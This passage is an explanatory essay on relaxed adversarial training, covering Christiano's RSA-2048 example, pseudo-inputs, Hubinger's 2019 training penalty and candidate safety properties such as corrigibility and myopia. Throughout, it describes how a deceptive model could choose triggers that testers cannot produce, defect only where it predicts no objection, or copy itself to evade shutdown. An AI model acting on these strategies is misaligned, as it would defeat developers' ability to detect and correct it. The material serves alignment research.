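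Suppose an adversary searching for an input on which this model misbehaves has perfect tools for reading the model's internals, and it finds the rule and understands it completely. Ordinary adversarial training counts only actual inputs, and the adversary still can't produce one that triggers the rule because it can't factor the number. The developers therefore have no failure to train on. Years later, somebody factors the number and publishes the result. If many copies of the model are running by then, they may all encounter the factors and misbehave in the same week.

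Clean tests give some assurance against ordinary rare failures. But a billion clean tests give no more assurance than ten against the model that misbehaves only when given the factors, because the tests could not have included the dangerous input. Understanding the model better doesn't help the adversary either, as long as it has to produce the actual input.

The model that waits for the factors is a case of conditional defection, and the same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. How well a date works depends on how the model checks it. If the model merely looks for "2030" at the top of a document, an adversary can type that. If it checks whether the news, prices and software versions in its input fit together as they would in the real 2030, the adversary has to fabricate all of them consistently. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes on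 Christiano's ideas, describes a condition that is even harder to fake, in which the model waits for a blockchain of a certain length. A blockchain is a public ledger, and in some of them each new block requires a great deal of computation. A long enough chain might well exist by 2030 but be practically impossible to make before then, so the model can use it to check the date.

No one expects gradient descent to write a rule about RSA-2048 into a network, and Christiano called the example silly. The example matters because a deceptive model would have a reason to choose a condition of this kind for itself. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a formal game that shows how much choosing the condition helps. An attacker chooses an ordinary function and a backdoored one that behaves almost identically but differs on a particular trigger input. A defender receives either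 the ordinary function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which. If the attacker may choose the trigger, the defender in general can't do better than chance.

A small example shows how this can happen. The attacker fills a long table with random zeros and ones, picks a row at random as the trigger, and makes a second table by flipping the entry in that row. The second table is just as random as the original, and the trigger is just as random as any other row. The defender can read every entry and still can't identify the trigger, because the table doesn't show what the entry should have been. An overseer of an AI system is in a better position, since it can usually recognise sabotage when it sees it. But it needs some way to see the behaviour first, and in ordinary adversarial training the unfactored number prevents that.

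### Describing the input

Christiano's remedy was to let the adversary submit a pseudo-input, which is a description of a class of inputs. Against the model that waits for the factors, the adversary submits "an input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". The overseer must judge whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits. Nobody has factored the number, so nobody can run the model on such an input, and the overseer must infer the answer from what it knows about the model, for example by reading the rule in its internals. If the answer is yes, the adversary wins the round and the developers penalise the model.

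This seems a fair way to treat the model. The notes on Christiano's ideas give the example of an AI that will kill all humans if someone shows it the solution to a certain logic puzzle. Developers who find that rule in the AI can reasonably object to it even if they can't solve the puzzle.

Hubinger quotes two requirements that Christiano placed on pseudo-inputs. It must still be "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on them. And if the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-inputs, it must be easy for the adversary to find one.

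The description "an input that contains X" meets the requirement that the model be able to pass the test, because it specifies only the input and not how the model reacts. A well-behaved model that receives the factors of RSA-2048 can remark that this is impressive and continue its work. The adversary's success depends on the model, so the test distinguishes good models from bad ones.

Christiano's example of an invalid pseudo-input is a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone. No model can behave well in a situation defined by its behaving badly, so even a perfectly safe model would fail every time, and changing its parameters in training would not change the penalty. Similarly, an employer could learn something about a cashier by asking what she would do if a customer left a wallet on the counter, but nothing by asking what she would do in a situation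 that made her steal.

The grammatical form of a description isn't enough to rule out the invalid ones. "An input that contains X" is harmless if X is a pair of prime numbers, but X could also be "an argument that would persuade this model to build a weapon", which puts the bad behaviour back into the description. This description may reflect a real danger, since someone might find such an argument, or it may be that no person could ever write one. The developers have to decide which descriptions count, and Hubinger doubted that a rule for this would be natural to implement. His version of the training penalty replaces most of that rule by weighting each description by how likely it is to come true in deployment.

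Any actual input can also be written as a pseudo-input, namely "the input identical to this one", so the relaxed adversary can do everything the ordinary adversary could and more. If the overseer judges correctly and no pseudo-input defeats the model, no real input does either.

### Where the word "relaxed" comes from

The idea of giving an attacker more freedom than it really has comes from optimisation and the verification of neural networks. The basic problem there is the adversarial example, such as a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to see. A certified defence tries to prove that no change within a given limit can fool the classifier. An exact proof requires finding the worst allowed change, which is extremely hard for a large network. A certified defence instead enlarges the set of allowed attacks in a way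 that makes the worst one easy to compute. If even that attack fails, every real attack fails too. Christiano had already shown with simple programs in 2018 that this method can reject a safe system. A network small enough to work out by hand shows why this happens and what it takes to avoid it.

Networks are often built from units called ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0. Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 that computes

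f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

At most one of the two units is active for any x, so f(x) is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. If an output above 1.5 is unacceptable, the network is safe.

A simple certified defence bounds each unit separately. As x runs from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each take values between 0 and 1. The defence lets the attacker choose any value in this range for each unit. The worst choice is 1 for both, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, the safe network fails the test, even though no input produces these values, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

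Christiano's two requirements conflict here. The relaxed attacker's search is very easy because it only has to add two maximum values, and the same method runs quickly on networks with millions of units. But this network can't pass, even though nothing is wrong with it. If the attacker has to use actual values of x, the network passes, but in general the search is much harder. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 50 of them may have up to 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) combinations to examine.

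There are two ways to fix this. One is to change the network until it passes. Multiplying its output by 0.75 brings the attacker's best result down to 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which is just within the limit. But if the network's task was to report the size of x, its answers are now a quarter too small. With x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average error rises from 0 to 0.125. The network's true maximum was already well below the limit, so this accuracy was lost only because the test is crude.

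The other way is to give the attacker less freedom. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. So we can let the attacker choose x, and then let it choose any value for each unit from zero up to this line. The unit ReLU(x) can be at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) can be at most (1 − x)/2. Their sum is at most

(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

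The network now passes comfortably because the test takes into account that both units depend on the same x. The attacker can still cheat by claiming a total of 1 at x = 0, where the true value is 0, but this is not enough to make the network fail. Keeping track of such connections takes more computation, and a large network has a great many of them.

A good relaxation therefore ignores only connections that don't matter for the property in question. A wide safety margin makes this much easier, as Christiano had suggested in 2018. If the limit had been 3, the crude test would have been good enough.

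Pseudo-inputs are only partly comparable to the relaxation in the ReLU example, where the relaxed attack is a pair of numbers and simple arithmetic gives the worst pair. A certified defence of that kind makes the attacker's search easy and requires no judgement. Pseudo-inputs remove the need to construct the input, but no such arithmetic exists for "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer has to understand the model well enough to predict how it would react to something it has never seen, and a clean result is only as good as those predictions.

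### Conditions that nothing satisfies

The attack on the ReLU network amounted to a description that no input fits. Such descriptions are easy to write in ordinary language. "An input that contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 97" sounds much like the description involving RSA-2048, but 97 is prime, so no such numbers exist. A model that would misbehave on seeing them will never misbehave for that reason. In an online discussion of Christiano's example, one commenter objected that it isn't enough for an adversary to show that the model behaves badly if some condition holds, because there is no guarantee that anything could meet the condition.

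How serious this is depends on what the adversary must show. If the adversary must show that the model misbehaves on every input that fits the description, the claim is vacuously true when no input fits. Even a model that always declines would then count as misbehaving. If the adversary must instead show that some input fits and that the model misbehaves on it, an impossible description no longer counts against any model, but the adversary has to prove that the input exists.

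For RSA-2048 this proof is available. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the adversary can prove that the factors exist, and therefore that a string containing them exists. Hubinger points out that a deceptive model could choose a condition that avoids this, such as the appearance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists, so the adversary can't show that it does. The commenter suggested another condition, based on SHA-512, a standard function that turns any text into a string of 512 bits. Mathematicians strongly expect that some text produces 512 zeros, but nobody has proved it.

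The Riemann hypothesis example is more worrying than the all-zeros one. Finding a text that gives all zeros by trial and error would take around 10¹⁵⁴ attempts, so a model that behaves unacceptably only when it sees one will in practice never do so. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, might appear next year. Developers need to know how likely the condition is to be met while the model is in use, and a proof that a triggering input exists is a poor substitute for that. A test that rejects models only on the basis of such a proof would accept the Riemann hypothesis model. If someone proved that the all-zeros text exists, the test would reject a model that is harmless in practice.

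One could also drop the demand for existence and accept some false alarms. This probably does little harm where the model contains an explicit rule. An engineering assistant doesn't need a rule that would make it sabotage power stations in some circumstance, possible or not, so training can remove the rule without making the assistant worse. False alarms do more harm when the impossible description confuses an otherwise sensible model. One such description is "an input that contains a correct proof of a conjecture and a correct proof that the conjecture is false". Any conclusion follows validly from a genuine contradiction, including that the power station must be destroyed. A model that follows arguments carefully might therefore look dangerous on this description for the same reason that it is good at mathematics, and penalising it would make it worse at its job without making anyone safer.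 This is the toy network's problem again, with two claims that are each possible but can't both be true.

### Whether the adversary can find the description

Even if every description were satisfiable, the adversary would still have to come up with the right one. Pseudo-inputs let it describe the factors of RSA-2048 without computing them, but it has to know that the model behaves unacceptably when it sees those factors. In the same discussion, another participant noted that the network could contain this rule in an arbitrarily obfuscated form, and that checking whether two circuits do the same thing in general takes a lot of computation. An adversary with realistic resources might then be unable to tell a network that contains the rule from one that doesn't.

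A reader of Hubinger's proposal objected that the adversary has a harder task than the model. The adversary has to propose situations that lead to bad behaviour, while the model only has to recognise such a situation when it arises, and proposing a solution is usually harder than checking one. Relaxation narrows this gap, since a short description is easier to produce than the situation it describes, but doesn't close it.

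The reader added that the model might not know in advance which inputs would lead it to misbehave. The RSA example is misleadingly simple because it contains a rule that somebody could in principle read. Hubinger discusses a harder case, in which a model behaves well only because it has not thought things through, and would become deceptive with more time or information. Such a model contains no trigger for an adversary to copy into a pseudo-input. The adversary would have to guess a description such as "an input that contains convincing evidence that nobody will ever check this model's work again", and the overseer would have to predict what the model would conclude after reading that evidence.

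## 2019: Hubinger's training penalty and the conditions it depends on

Pseudo-inputs let an adversary describe a situation that nobody can create, but developers still have to turn the overseer's judgement of that situation into something gradient descent can reduce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which Hubinger published in September 2019, does this by adding a penalty to the model's loss. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue the objective its developers trained it on rather than another goal that happened to score well, as with the agent that learned to go to red things. Most of the post covers what would have to be true for a low penalty to mean that the model is safe.

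### A yes-or-no penalty

In the simplest version Amp(M), a human answering questions with help from the model M, acts as both adversary and overseer. It first names a pseudo-input on which M seems especially likely to do something unacceptable. Hubinger writes this answer as Adv(M). It is ordinary text, which the training procedure treats as the description of a situation. Amp(M) then judges whether M would behave unacceptably in that situation, and the judgement is the penalty:

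L = C(M, Adv(M)).

C is the unacceptability checker, and L is 1 if C answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Suppose M is an engineering assistant and Amp(M) proposes "a request from a customer who plans to replace this model". If Amp(M) concludes that M would quietly weaken that customer's designs, the penalty is 1, and training changes M to reduce it. If Amp(M) concludes that M would treat this customer like any other, the penalty is 0.

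A yes-or-no answer treats all descriptions alike, so a model that would sabotage designs for anyone who writes in Portuguese gets the same penalty of 1 as a model that would do it only after a confirmed message from another galaxy. Developers should care far more about the first model. This version also needs a rule to exclude descriptions that already include the misbehaviour, since every model fails on those.

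### Weighting each description by its likelihood

Hubinger's second version replaces the yes or no with two probabilities. It treats a pseudo-input as a predicate α, a statement that is true or false of each actual input x, such as "x contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". Let x be an input drawn from deployment. P(α(x)) is the probability that x fits the description, and P(C(M,x) | α(x)) is the probability that M behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits. The adversary looks for the α with the largest product, and that product is the penalty:

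L = P(α(x)) · P(C(M,x) | α(x)).

Amp(M) estimates both factors. If 2% of customers write in Portuguese and M would certainly sabotage their designs, the penalty is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If only one request in a trillion contains a message from another galaxy, the penalty for certain sabotage in that case is one in a trillion.

The weighting removes most of the need to exclude unfair descriptions. For "an input that makes M want to kill everyone", the second factor is 1 for every model, because the description guarantees unacceptable behavior. The first factor, the chance that such an input turns up, differs between models. It is practically zero for a model that no realistic message could turn against people, and much higher for one that an ordinary argument would persuade. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making M safer, which was impossible without the weighting because every model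 failed. Descriptions that no input satisfies also stop mattering, because their first factor is zero.

The penalty can understate the risk from a rare trigger that would reach many copies at once. Suppose (the numbers are invented) there is a 5% chance that somebody proves the Riemann hypothesis while the assistant is in use, and that 1,000 of its billion requests would then contain the proof. The chance that a randomly drawn request contains it is 0.05 × 1,000/1,000,000,000, or one in 20 million. An assistant that sabotages a power station whenever it sees the proof gets a penalty of only one in 20 million, although there is a 5% chance that it will sabotage one at some point.

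Hubinger gives an alternative formula that treats deployment as a fixed set of inputs. Its first factor is the chance that at least one input fits α, which here is 5%. The second factor, as written, is the chance that the statement "if this input fits α, M behaves unacceptably" is true of at least one input. The statement is automatically true of any input that doesn't fit α, so this factor is close to 1 even for a harmless model. The second factor should presumably be the chance that M behaves unacceptably at least once, given that some input fits α. With that change, the penalty is the correct 5%.

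These probabilities are also hard to define. M is a fixed network, so whether it misbehaves on a given input is a logical fact, like the millionth digit of π, and Hubinger notes that probabilities are not in general well defined for such facts. A system can still give a sensible price for a fact it can't compute, and he suggests asking Amp(M) for one. The price is for a contract that pays $1 if the input fits α and M misbehaves, refunds the buyer if the input doesn't fit, and otherwise pays nothing. If q is the break-even price, the contract returns P(α and C) + q·P(not α) on average. Setting this equal to q gives q = P(α and C)/P(α), which is the second factor.

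### A lower bound on the true risk

Multiplying the two factors gives the probability that an input fits the description and M misbehaves on it. M may also misbehave on inputs that don't fit, so

P(α(x)) · P(C(M,x) | α(x)) ≤ P(C(M,x)).

The right-hand side is the true risk per input, which Hubinger approximates with the largest product. He states that the two are equal only if some description fits exactly the inputs on which M misbehaves. A commenter pointed out that this is too strict, because the description may also fit harmless inputs, provided it fits every input on which M misbehaves. Suppose M misbehaves on one request in 10,000, and all of those requests are among the 1% that mention pressure vessels. Then M misbehaves on 1% of the requests that mention them, and the description "a request that mentions a pressure vessel" gives 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000, which equals the true risk.

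The penalty can be far too low if the adversary's description covers only some of the failures. Suppose M has 100 triggers, no two of which ever occur together. Each appears in one request in a million, and M always fails when it sees one. The true risk is one in 10,000, but a description of any single trigger gives a penalty of only one in a million. Developers who accept any penalty below one in 100,000 would pass this model, even though its risk is ten times their limit. Removing the triggers one at a time wouldn't lower the penalty until the last one was gone, because describing any remaining trigger would still give a penalty of one in a million.

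The adversary can do better by joining descriptions with "or". A description that lists all 100 triggers gives the correct risk, and one that lists 30 of them gives 30 in a million. To get close to the correct risk, the adversary must know most of the triggers and the format must allow long descriptions. "Any input at all" also covers every failure, but then the first factor is 1 and the second is how often M misbehaves, which was the original question.

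All of this assumes correct probabilities, but the penalty uses estimates. An adversary that searches for the largest product will tend to pick a description whose risk Amp(M) overestimated. If 1,000 descriptions each have a true product of one in a million, and the estimates range from a tenth of the truth to ten times the truth, the penalty will probably be close to one in 100,000. The penalty can therefore be too high because the adversary found a description whose risk the overseer overestimated, or too low because the adversary missed triggers.

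### Why a model pays for being unreadable

The penalty is an estimate, so it depends on what the overseer can find out about M as well as on what M would do. Suppose two engineering assistants are equally harmless. The adversary submits "a request with convincing evidence that nobody will check the answer", which fits one request in 1,000. Before looking inside either model, the overseer estimates a 1% chance that each would sabotage its answer to such a request.

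The first model is transparent, so the overseer can follow how it arrives at a design and see that evidence about checking plays no part. The overseer's estimate falls to one in 100,000, and the penalty is 1/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 100 million. The second model is opaque, and the overseer can make no sense of its internals, so the estimate stays at 1%. The penalty is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher for the same behaviour.

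Training can therefore lower the second model's penalty by making the model easier to read, even if none of its answers change. If the developers accept only penalties below one in ten million, they will reject this model. They will also reject a dangerous model that is equally hard to read, since it gets the same penalty, but they will lose some harmless models.

The developers would have to weight the penalty heavily for this to influence training. If the opaque model's loss on its ordinary task is 0.01 lower, they would have to multiply the penalty by more than about 1,000 for the total loss to favour the transparent model. The overseer must also start out uncertain. If it initially put the chance of sabotage at one in a billion, because it had never seen an assistant sabotage anything, it would pass the opaque model without inspecting it.

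The more easily a dangerous model could produce the same readings, the less an inspection should lower the estimate. If the 1% is the chance that a model is dangerous, the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose every safe model gives a reassuring reading and one dangerous model in 50 can fake it. A reassuring reading then lowers the odds to 1 to 4,950, or a chance of about one in 5,000. The example's one in 100,000 is justified only if no more than about one dangerous model in 1,000 can fake the reading.

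### Models with no bad rule to find

Hubinger tests the proposal on several hard cases, including models that fail at random and models that wait for a trigger. In some of the other cases, an overseer could examine M thoroughly and find nothing wrong yet.

One such case is meta-learning, in which the model itself runs a learning process. Suppose the engineering assistant trains a small control program on the records at a chemical plant. If low pressure and a low gauge reading always went together in the records, the program may learn to keep the reading low, even if the assistant has exactly the right objective. The program could then keep the reading low by interfering with the gauge. A guarantee about the assistant doesn't automatically extend to whatever it trains, and Hubinger describes this as the problem of "forwarding" the guarantee. A deceptive model could even misbehave by choosing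 a learning method that tends to produce programs that share its goal.

Hubinger calls a model suboptimality aligned if it behaves well only because of a gap in its reasoning. For example, a model whose goal is to get as many of its designs built as possible may report costs honestly because it has not worked out that false figures would get more designs approved. The overseer must therefore check both the model's present behaviour and that nothing it meets in deployment will fill the gap. This is even harder if the model meets hostile systems, since another AI could look for exactly the message that would make it deceptive.

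Hubinger pointed to this case in reply to the reader who objected that proposing a bad situation is harder for the adversary than recognising one is for the model. The reader then reasoned that, apart from this case, a model that misbehaves in some situation may already have had to think of that situation, and an adversary with good enough tools could copy the result. The adversary's disadvantage would then be confined mainly to models with no plan for it to copy. The reader left open whether suboptimality alignment covers all such models and how big a challenge they are.

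In the case Hubinger calls acceptability modelling, M has its own version of the unacceptability test, written C⁻, and uses it to choose actions. If C⁻ differs from the overseer's C only on designs for underwater structures, M's good behaviour on everything else won't reveal the difference. The overseer has to find any such difference, and Hubinger thinks a record of how training shaped C⁻ would help. The most worrying possibility is that M uses C⁻ to predict what the overseer will object to, and defects only where it expects no objection. An accurate C⁻ would then help M evade the overseer, so even a perfect match between the two tests would not show that M is safe.

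### An overseer built from the model it oversees

The adversary, the checker and the probability estimates all come from Amp(M), and Amp(M) contains M. Hubinger divides the resulting difficulty into two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep Amp(M) acceptable if M is not. If M works against its developers, it can give the human misleading answers to the subquestions that are supposed to expose it. The oversight problem is how to ensure that Amp(M), even if it is acceptable, can turn an unacceptable M into an acceptable one.

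Hubinger's approach to the recursion problem depends on having humans in the loop, at least at the beginning, so that Amp(M) is more capable and better aligned than M alone. He also requires only that the scheme work for the models that training could pass through, so it may fail completely on a finished deceptive model as long as training never produces one.

One way to arrange this is to let an old, trusted model oversee newer ones. Suppose training produces a sequence of models M₁, M₂, M₃, …. Let r be the smallest number of steps after which a new model could deceive Amp(Mᵢ), the overseer built from the old model Mᵢ. Just before that point, at step i + r − 1, Amp(Mᵢ) inspects the latest model. If that model is unacceptable, Amp(Mᵢ) uses a binary search over the models produced since step i to find where they became unacceptable. It inspects the model halfway along, then the one halfway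 through whichever half contains the change, and so on. If r is 1,025, the search covers 1,024 models and takes about ten inspections. Training then restarts from just before the bad step, with a change that fixes the problem.

The scheme still works if a new model becomes unacceptable during those r steps, as long as it can't yet convince Amp(Mᵢ) that it is acceptable. But nobody knows r. If the developers believe it is 1,025 and a model learns to fool Amp(Mᵢ) after 300 steps, the inspection at step 1,024 comes too late. Better oversight makes r larger, so Hubinger expects the difficulty of the recursion problem to depend heavily on the oversight problem.

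In a later exchange with a critic of transparency tools, Hubinger argued that developers have already lost if they must tell whether an arbitrary model is deceptive. He thought they should instead use the tools to guide training so that it never reaches a model that is trying to trick them. The critic thought this was probably too pessimistic unless the model was much smarter than its overseer, because developers could train an overseer to detect deception by inspecting models. But the critic agreed that watching all of training would probably make the guarantee much stronger.

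### Four conditions for oversight

Let ε be the largest chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment that the developers will accept. Hubinger breaks the oversight problem into four conditions:

1. If Amp(M) estimates the chance at less than ε, the true chance is less than ε.
2. If a model's true chance is greater than ε, there is a pseudo-input that would convince Amp(M) of this.
3. The adversary can find such a pseudo-input without great difficulty.
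4. There is a model, not too hard to find, for which Amp(M) is confident that the chance is less than ε.

For its low estimates to deserve trust, the overseer needs to know what counts as unacceptable. Hubinger assumes that the line is clear enough for a model to learn. A reader doubted that people could settle this before deployment, because they would be judging behaviour in future worlds that they can't yet understand, even with powerful assistance. The overseer also needs to forecast what inputs M will meet. It can be unsure about most descriptions, as long as the evidence can still bring the combined estimate below its starting point. Hubinger saw a possible danger in this requirement, because if M also has to know how deployment differs from training, it may use that knowledge to decide when to defect.

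The same reader raised another problem with the forecast, which is that the inputs a deployed model meets depend partly on how training has shaped it. In an invented example, the adversary submits "a message from another copy of this model that proposes a plot against the operators". If the overseer expects such messages in deployment, the penalty is high, and training removes M's tendency to send them and to go along with them. The overseer then expects hardly any such messages, so the penalty disappears and nothing prevents the tendency from returning, which would raise the forecast again. The estimates may cycle, or there may be several stable answers, some worse than others. One remedy the reader suggested was to estimate what would happen if training stopped and the developers deployed the model immediately. This breaks the cycle, but the overseer must then reason about a deployment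 that will not take place.

Even with a perfect forecast, the overseer must predict M's behaviour on inputs that nobody can produce, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger argues that this may be tractable because the overseer only has to predict whether M behaves unacceptably, and a condition that M doesn't know about or can't test shouldn't affect that. Amp(M), as a stronger version of M, should know about the remaining conditions because M does.

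This argument has two weaknesses. First, a condition that M can't test may still correlate with something M responds to. For example, M may be unable to tell that it is the weekend, but still behave worse then because most weekend requests come from hobbyists, whom it treats badly. Second, and more seriously, a network may respond to a pattern that neither it nor its amplified version can describe.

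For a bad model, there must be a pseudo-input that exposes it, and developers can allow as wide a range of pseudo-inputs as they need. The pseudo-input must also convince Amp(M), which the bad model may be able to trick. Hubinger thinks this condition should not be too hard to meet, because Amp(M) doesn't need to be certain that the model is bad, only to avoid becoming confident that it is good. This also helps the adversary, which can submit any moderately plausible failure that the readable parts of an opaque model don't rule out. If the model is transparent, the adversary should be able to read the failure directly.

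The same default uncertainty makes it harder to approve a good model. Amp(M) must become highly confident that the model is safe, so an unreadable model fails however well it behaves. Hubinger therefore considers it most critical that a highly transparent and competitive model exists. An acceptable model would presumably try to make itself as readable as it can, but it may not succeed. In the invented example, the overseer had to go from one in 100 to one in 100,000, and even a well-intentioned model can't bring that about if the tools don't work on it.

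Hubinger mentions ensembling, or using several models together, as a way to make the search for a good model easier. If an answer goes out only when every model agrees, one acceptable model is enough to block an unacceptable answer. If each training run independently has an even chance of producing an acceptable model, five runs produce at least one with a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. As with copies that vote, though, the benefit disappears if the models share a flaw. Ensembling also doesn't explain why a run would have an even chance.

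### Where the work has to happen

Christiano had called constructing a good adversary the most fundamental obstruction. In Hubinger's version, the adversary can simply submit the description "an input on which M is unacceptable". The second factor is then 1, the first is the probability that M behaves unacceptably in deployment, and the penalty is exactly the true risk. But the adversary has contributed nothing, because Amp(M) still has to work out that probability. As Hubinger puts it, "the work still has to happen somewhere". Either the description contains a lot of useful information about how M fails, or Amp(M) has to discover that information.

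Using an adversary has two advantages over asking Amp(M) directly for the chance that M will behave unacceptably. First, a specific description of a possible failure is easier to check. If the adversary submits "a request to inspect a valve that the model has already inspected 90 times", the overseer can look for whatever part of M counts inspections, which is a much smaller job than reviewing the whole network. Developers can also restrict the format of descriptions so that the overseer can check every one. Second, a separate adversary can learn from its own reward, which Hubinger sets as the overseer's estimate of the chance of failure given the description. This reward would also need to include the likelihood of the description, since otherwise the adversary could always earn the maximum by submitting "an input on which M is unacceptable".

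A separate adversary might itself become deceptive, so it would need its own guarantee. Hubinger suggests giving it a task too narrow for it to learn deception, such as proving theorems. The adversary would produce proofs of the form "if α, then there is an input on which M behaves unacceptably", where α is now an assumption about the world. Amp(M) would estimate how likely α is to be true. For a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the adversary could assume that a proof exists, and Amp(M) would judge how likely that is. The adversary then wouldn't have to prove that the trigger exists, but developers still wouldn't learn how likely the trigger is to appear in deployment. The proofs would also be as hard to produce as those that verification needs.

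### Transparency as the core problem

Hubinger concludes that transparency is the core problem, since nearly every condition depends on it. The overseer must predict what M would do in situations where nobody can run it, and the transparency tools must resist deception by a bad model while revealing enough about a good one. He thinks the proposal should mostly work, with a few caveats, if there is a way to make a model transparent enough for Amp(M) to verify it without making it much harder to find or much worse at its task. Otherwise, he gives the proposal little chance of working.

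To define what oversight needs, Hubinger starts from Christiano's notion of ascription universality, which concerns when to trust one system's beliefs over another's. Ascription universality would require Amp(M) to be so well informed that we would trust its predictions over our own on every question, whatever we learned about its beliefs and M's. Oversight needs less than that, since Amp(M) doesn't have to be right about, say, football results. But the questions that matter for oversight are mostly about M's internal structure, where M would seem to have an advantage. His condition is that Amp(M) must know more about M than M does.

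He saw three routes to this knowledge. Transparency by inspection means applying tools to the finished model. Transparency by training means rewarding the model for being easy to understand while it learns. Transparency by architecture means building the network so that its parts are easier to interpret from the start. He expected that developers would need some combination of these, and that the combination would have to scale to much larger models. Rewarding transparency is risky because a model may learn to score well on the transparency tools without becoming easier to understand.

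Hubinger wants an overseer to be able to tell which facts M uses to produce its output, including facts the output never mentions, and which factors most affect M's decisions. If M behaves acceptably only while it believes that someone is checking, the overseer should see that the output depends heavily on that belief. The overseer should also know broadly what M would do in situations that nobody can create and, if M searches over possible plans, what the search optimizes for. These abilities overlap, but a tool could provide one without the others. For example, it could list the facts M knows without showing what M would do with them.

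Hubinger sketches two ways to combine the routes. In the first, the model has separate parts for a world model (its picture of how things are), an optimisation procedure (its method of finding good plans) and an objective. The architecture provides the separation, inspection confirms that no part of the world model is stored elsewhere, and training rewards the model for remaining easy to inspect. Amp(M) then has to check that the objective is the right one, but for the other parts it only has to check that they are neutral between different sets of values. This would considerably reduce the work of checking, because the world model of a capable system would be very large and the objective might be small.

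The editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, was sceptical that this could be an actual plan. He thought there were probably many ways to be intelligent that don't divide into a world model, a search and an objective, though a system divided that way might be worth studying for insight. A contributor to the newsletter also doubted that the division was necessary. When someone replied that the division was a minor part of the post, the editor withdrew his opinion from the newsletter because he could not say clearly what felt wrong. The doubt is still serious, because Hubinger's scheme assumes that models which search coherently for plans are the most competitive, which he presents as a conjecture. If capable networks mix knowledge and goals together, forcing the two apart may make them perform worse.

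His other scheme omits the objective. Developers train a model only to predict, check that it contains no optimisation procedure, and let a human use inspection tools to consult its knowledge when making decisions. A commenter doubted that a very accurate predictor could work without searching for solutions. To predict Apple's share price on the day it reveals a new phone, the model might need to estimate whether Apple's engineers had solved some technical problem, and the best way to do that might be to try solving it itself. Another participant answered that such a model could use some optimisation and still have an essentially passive relationship to the world. That is plausible, but the overseer would then have to show that the search serves only to make predictions, which is harder than checking that there is no search. Hubinger worried that a human with tools might not be competitive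 with a system that acts for itself.

Access to the world model could also help developers get a weaker, iid guarantee. If the overseer could read what M believes about training and deployment, developers might use M only in situations that M can't distinguish from training, or even train M to "forget" the differences it knows about. Under this guarantee, a model that never failed in training would still have the m/(m+n+1) chance of failure. Hubinger concluded that even this weaker guarantee would require developers to look inside the model.

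The post contains no experiment on a trained model, and its conditions are requirements that some future technique would have to meet. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, repeated that transparency is the main obstacle to relaxed adversarial training and still called for experiments to test whether the method works.

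## 2019 to 2026: Choosing the property the model must never violate

Hubinger's training penalty relies on an overseer who can tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, so the overseer needs a definition of "acceptable". Under Christiano's two conditions, the property must be enough for safety, and requiring it must not make the training problem much harder. Many properties might meet both conditions. The main candidates have been corrigibility, non-deception and myopia.

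### Corrigibility

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five criteria that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible system shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and does not press the button itself or get someone else to. Any successor it builds must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the system pursues its normal task.

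An overseer can test the first criterion by pressing the button. The second covers every situation in which the system might prefer to keep running, so an engineering assistant could pass a thousand shutdown tests and still copy itself to another server the first time it finds an unguarded one. To rule this out, the overseer has to know how the assistant takes shutdown into account when it plans. The criterion about successors extends this check to every program the assistant writes.

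A system loses more capability the more often it has to stop and ask. Keeping a shutdown button working barely reduces capability, but an assistant that waits for approval at each step can work only as fast as its operators respond.

Corrigibility also doesn't prevent some disasters. A corrigible assistant will help a malicious operator, and a careless operator may not press the shutdown button in time. Nayebi proves that a corrigible system can do more harm than good on average, and that a system can do more good than harm on average without being corrigible.

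### Non-deception

Non-deception is a weaker requirement. The model must not be behaving well only because it expects to pursue another goal later. This requirement should reduce performance little, since designing a good pump doesn't require a hidden plan. If deceptive models turn out to perform best, Hubinger thinks no method that keeps the same range of possible models can be both safe and competitive.

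Hubinger gives several reasons why it is hard to check that a model isn't deceptive. A deceptive model works against the inspection, and a model that isn't deceptive now may become so later. If inspectors catch early attempts because the model is still bad at hiding them, that is little evidence that they could catch a more capable model. Training against the detector may also make the model better at hiding.

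He also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. The theorem does not rule out a computable answer for a fixed network that reads inputs of limited length, because such a network has finitely many possible inputs. In practice, there are too many to check them all.

Non-deception also excludes too little. The agent that learned to go to red things was not deceiving anyone, and a powerful system that openly pursued the wrong goal would meet the requirement too. In some schemes, non-deception doesn't fit the task. In debate, one of the 11 proposals in Hubinger's 2020 overview, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and the second copy has to defend an answer it considers less likely to be right. Hubinger notes that developers would need a condition that permits this but still excludes deceptive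 alignment. Training the debaters to expose deception would also seem to require examples of deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create.

### Myopia

Hubinger's preferred candidate is myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a particular person would say, rather than by the output's consequences.

The agent on the 3×3 grid shows why this would rule out deception. It stayed away from corner B for two runs so that it could go there in three later ones. An agent that cares only about the current run goes straight to B, so the developers see the problem immediately and correct it.

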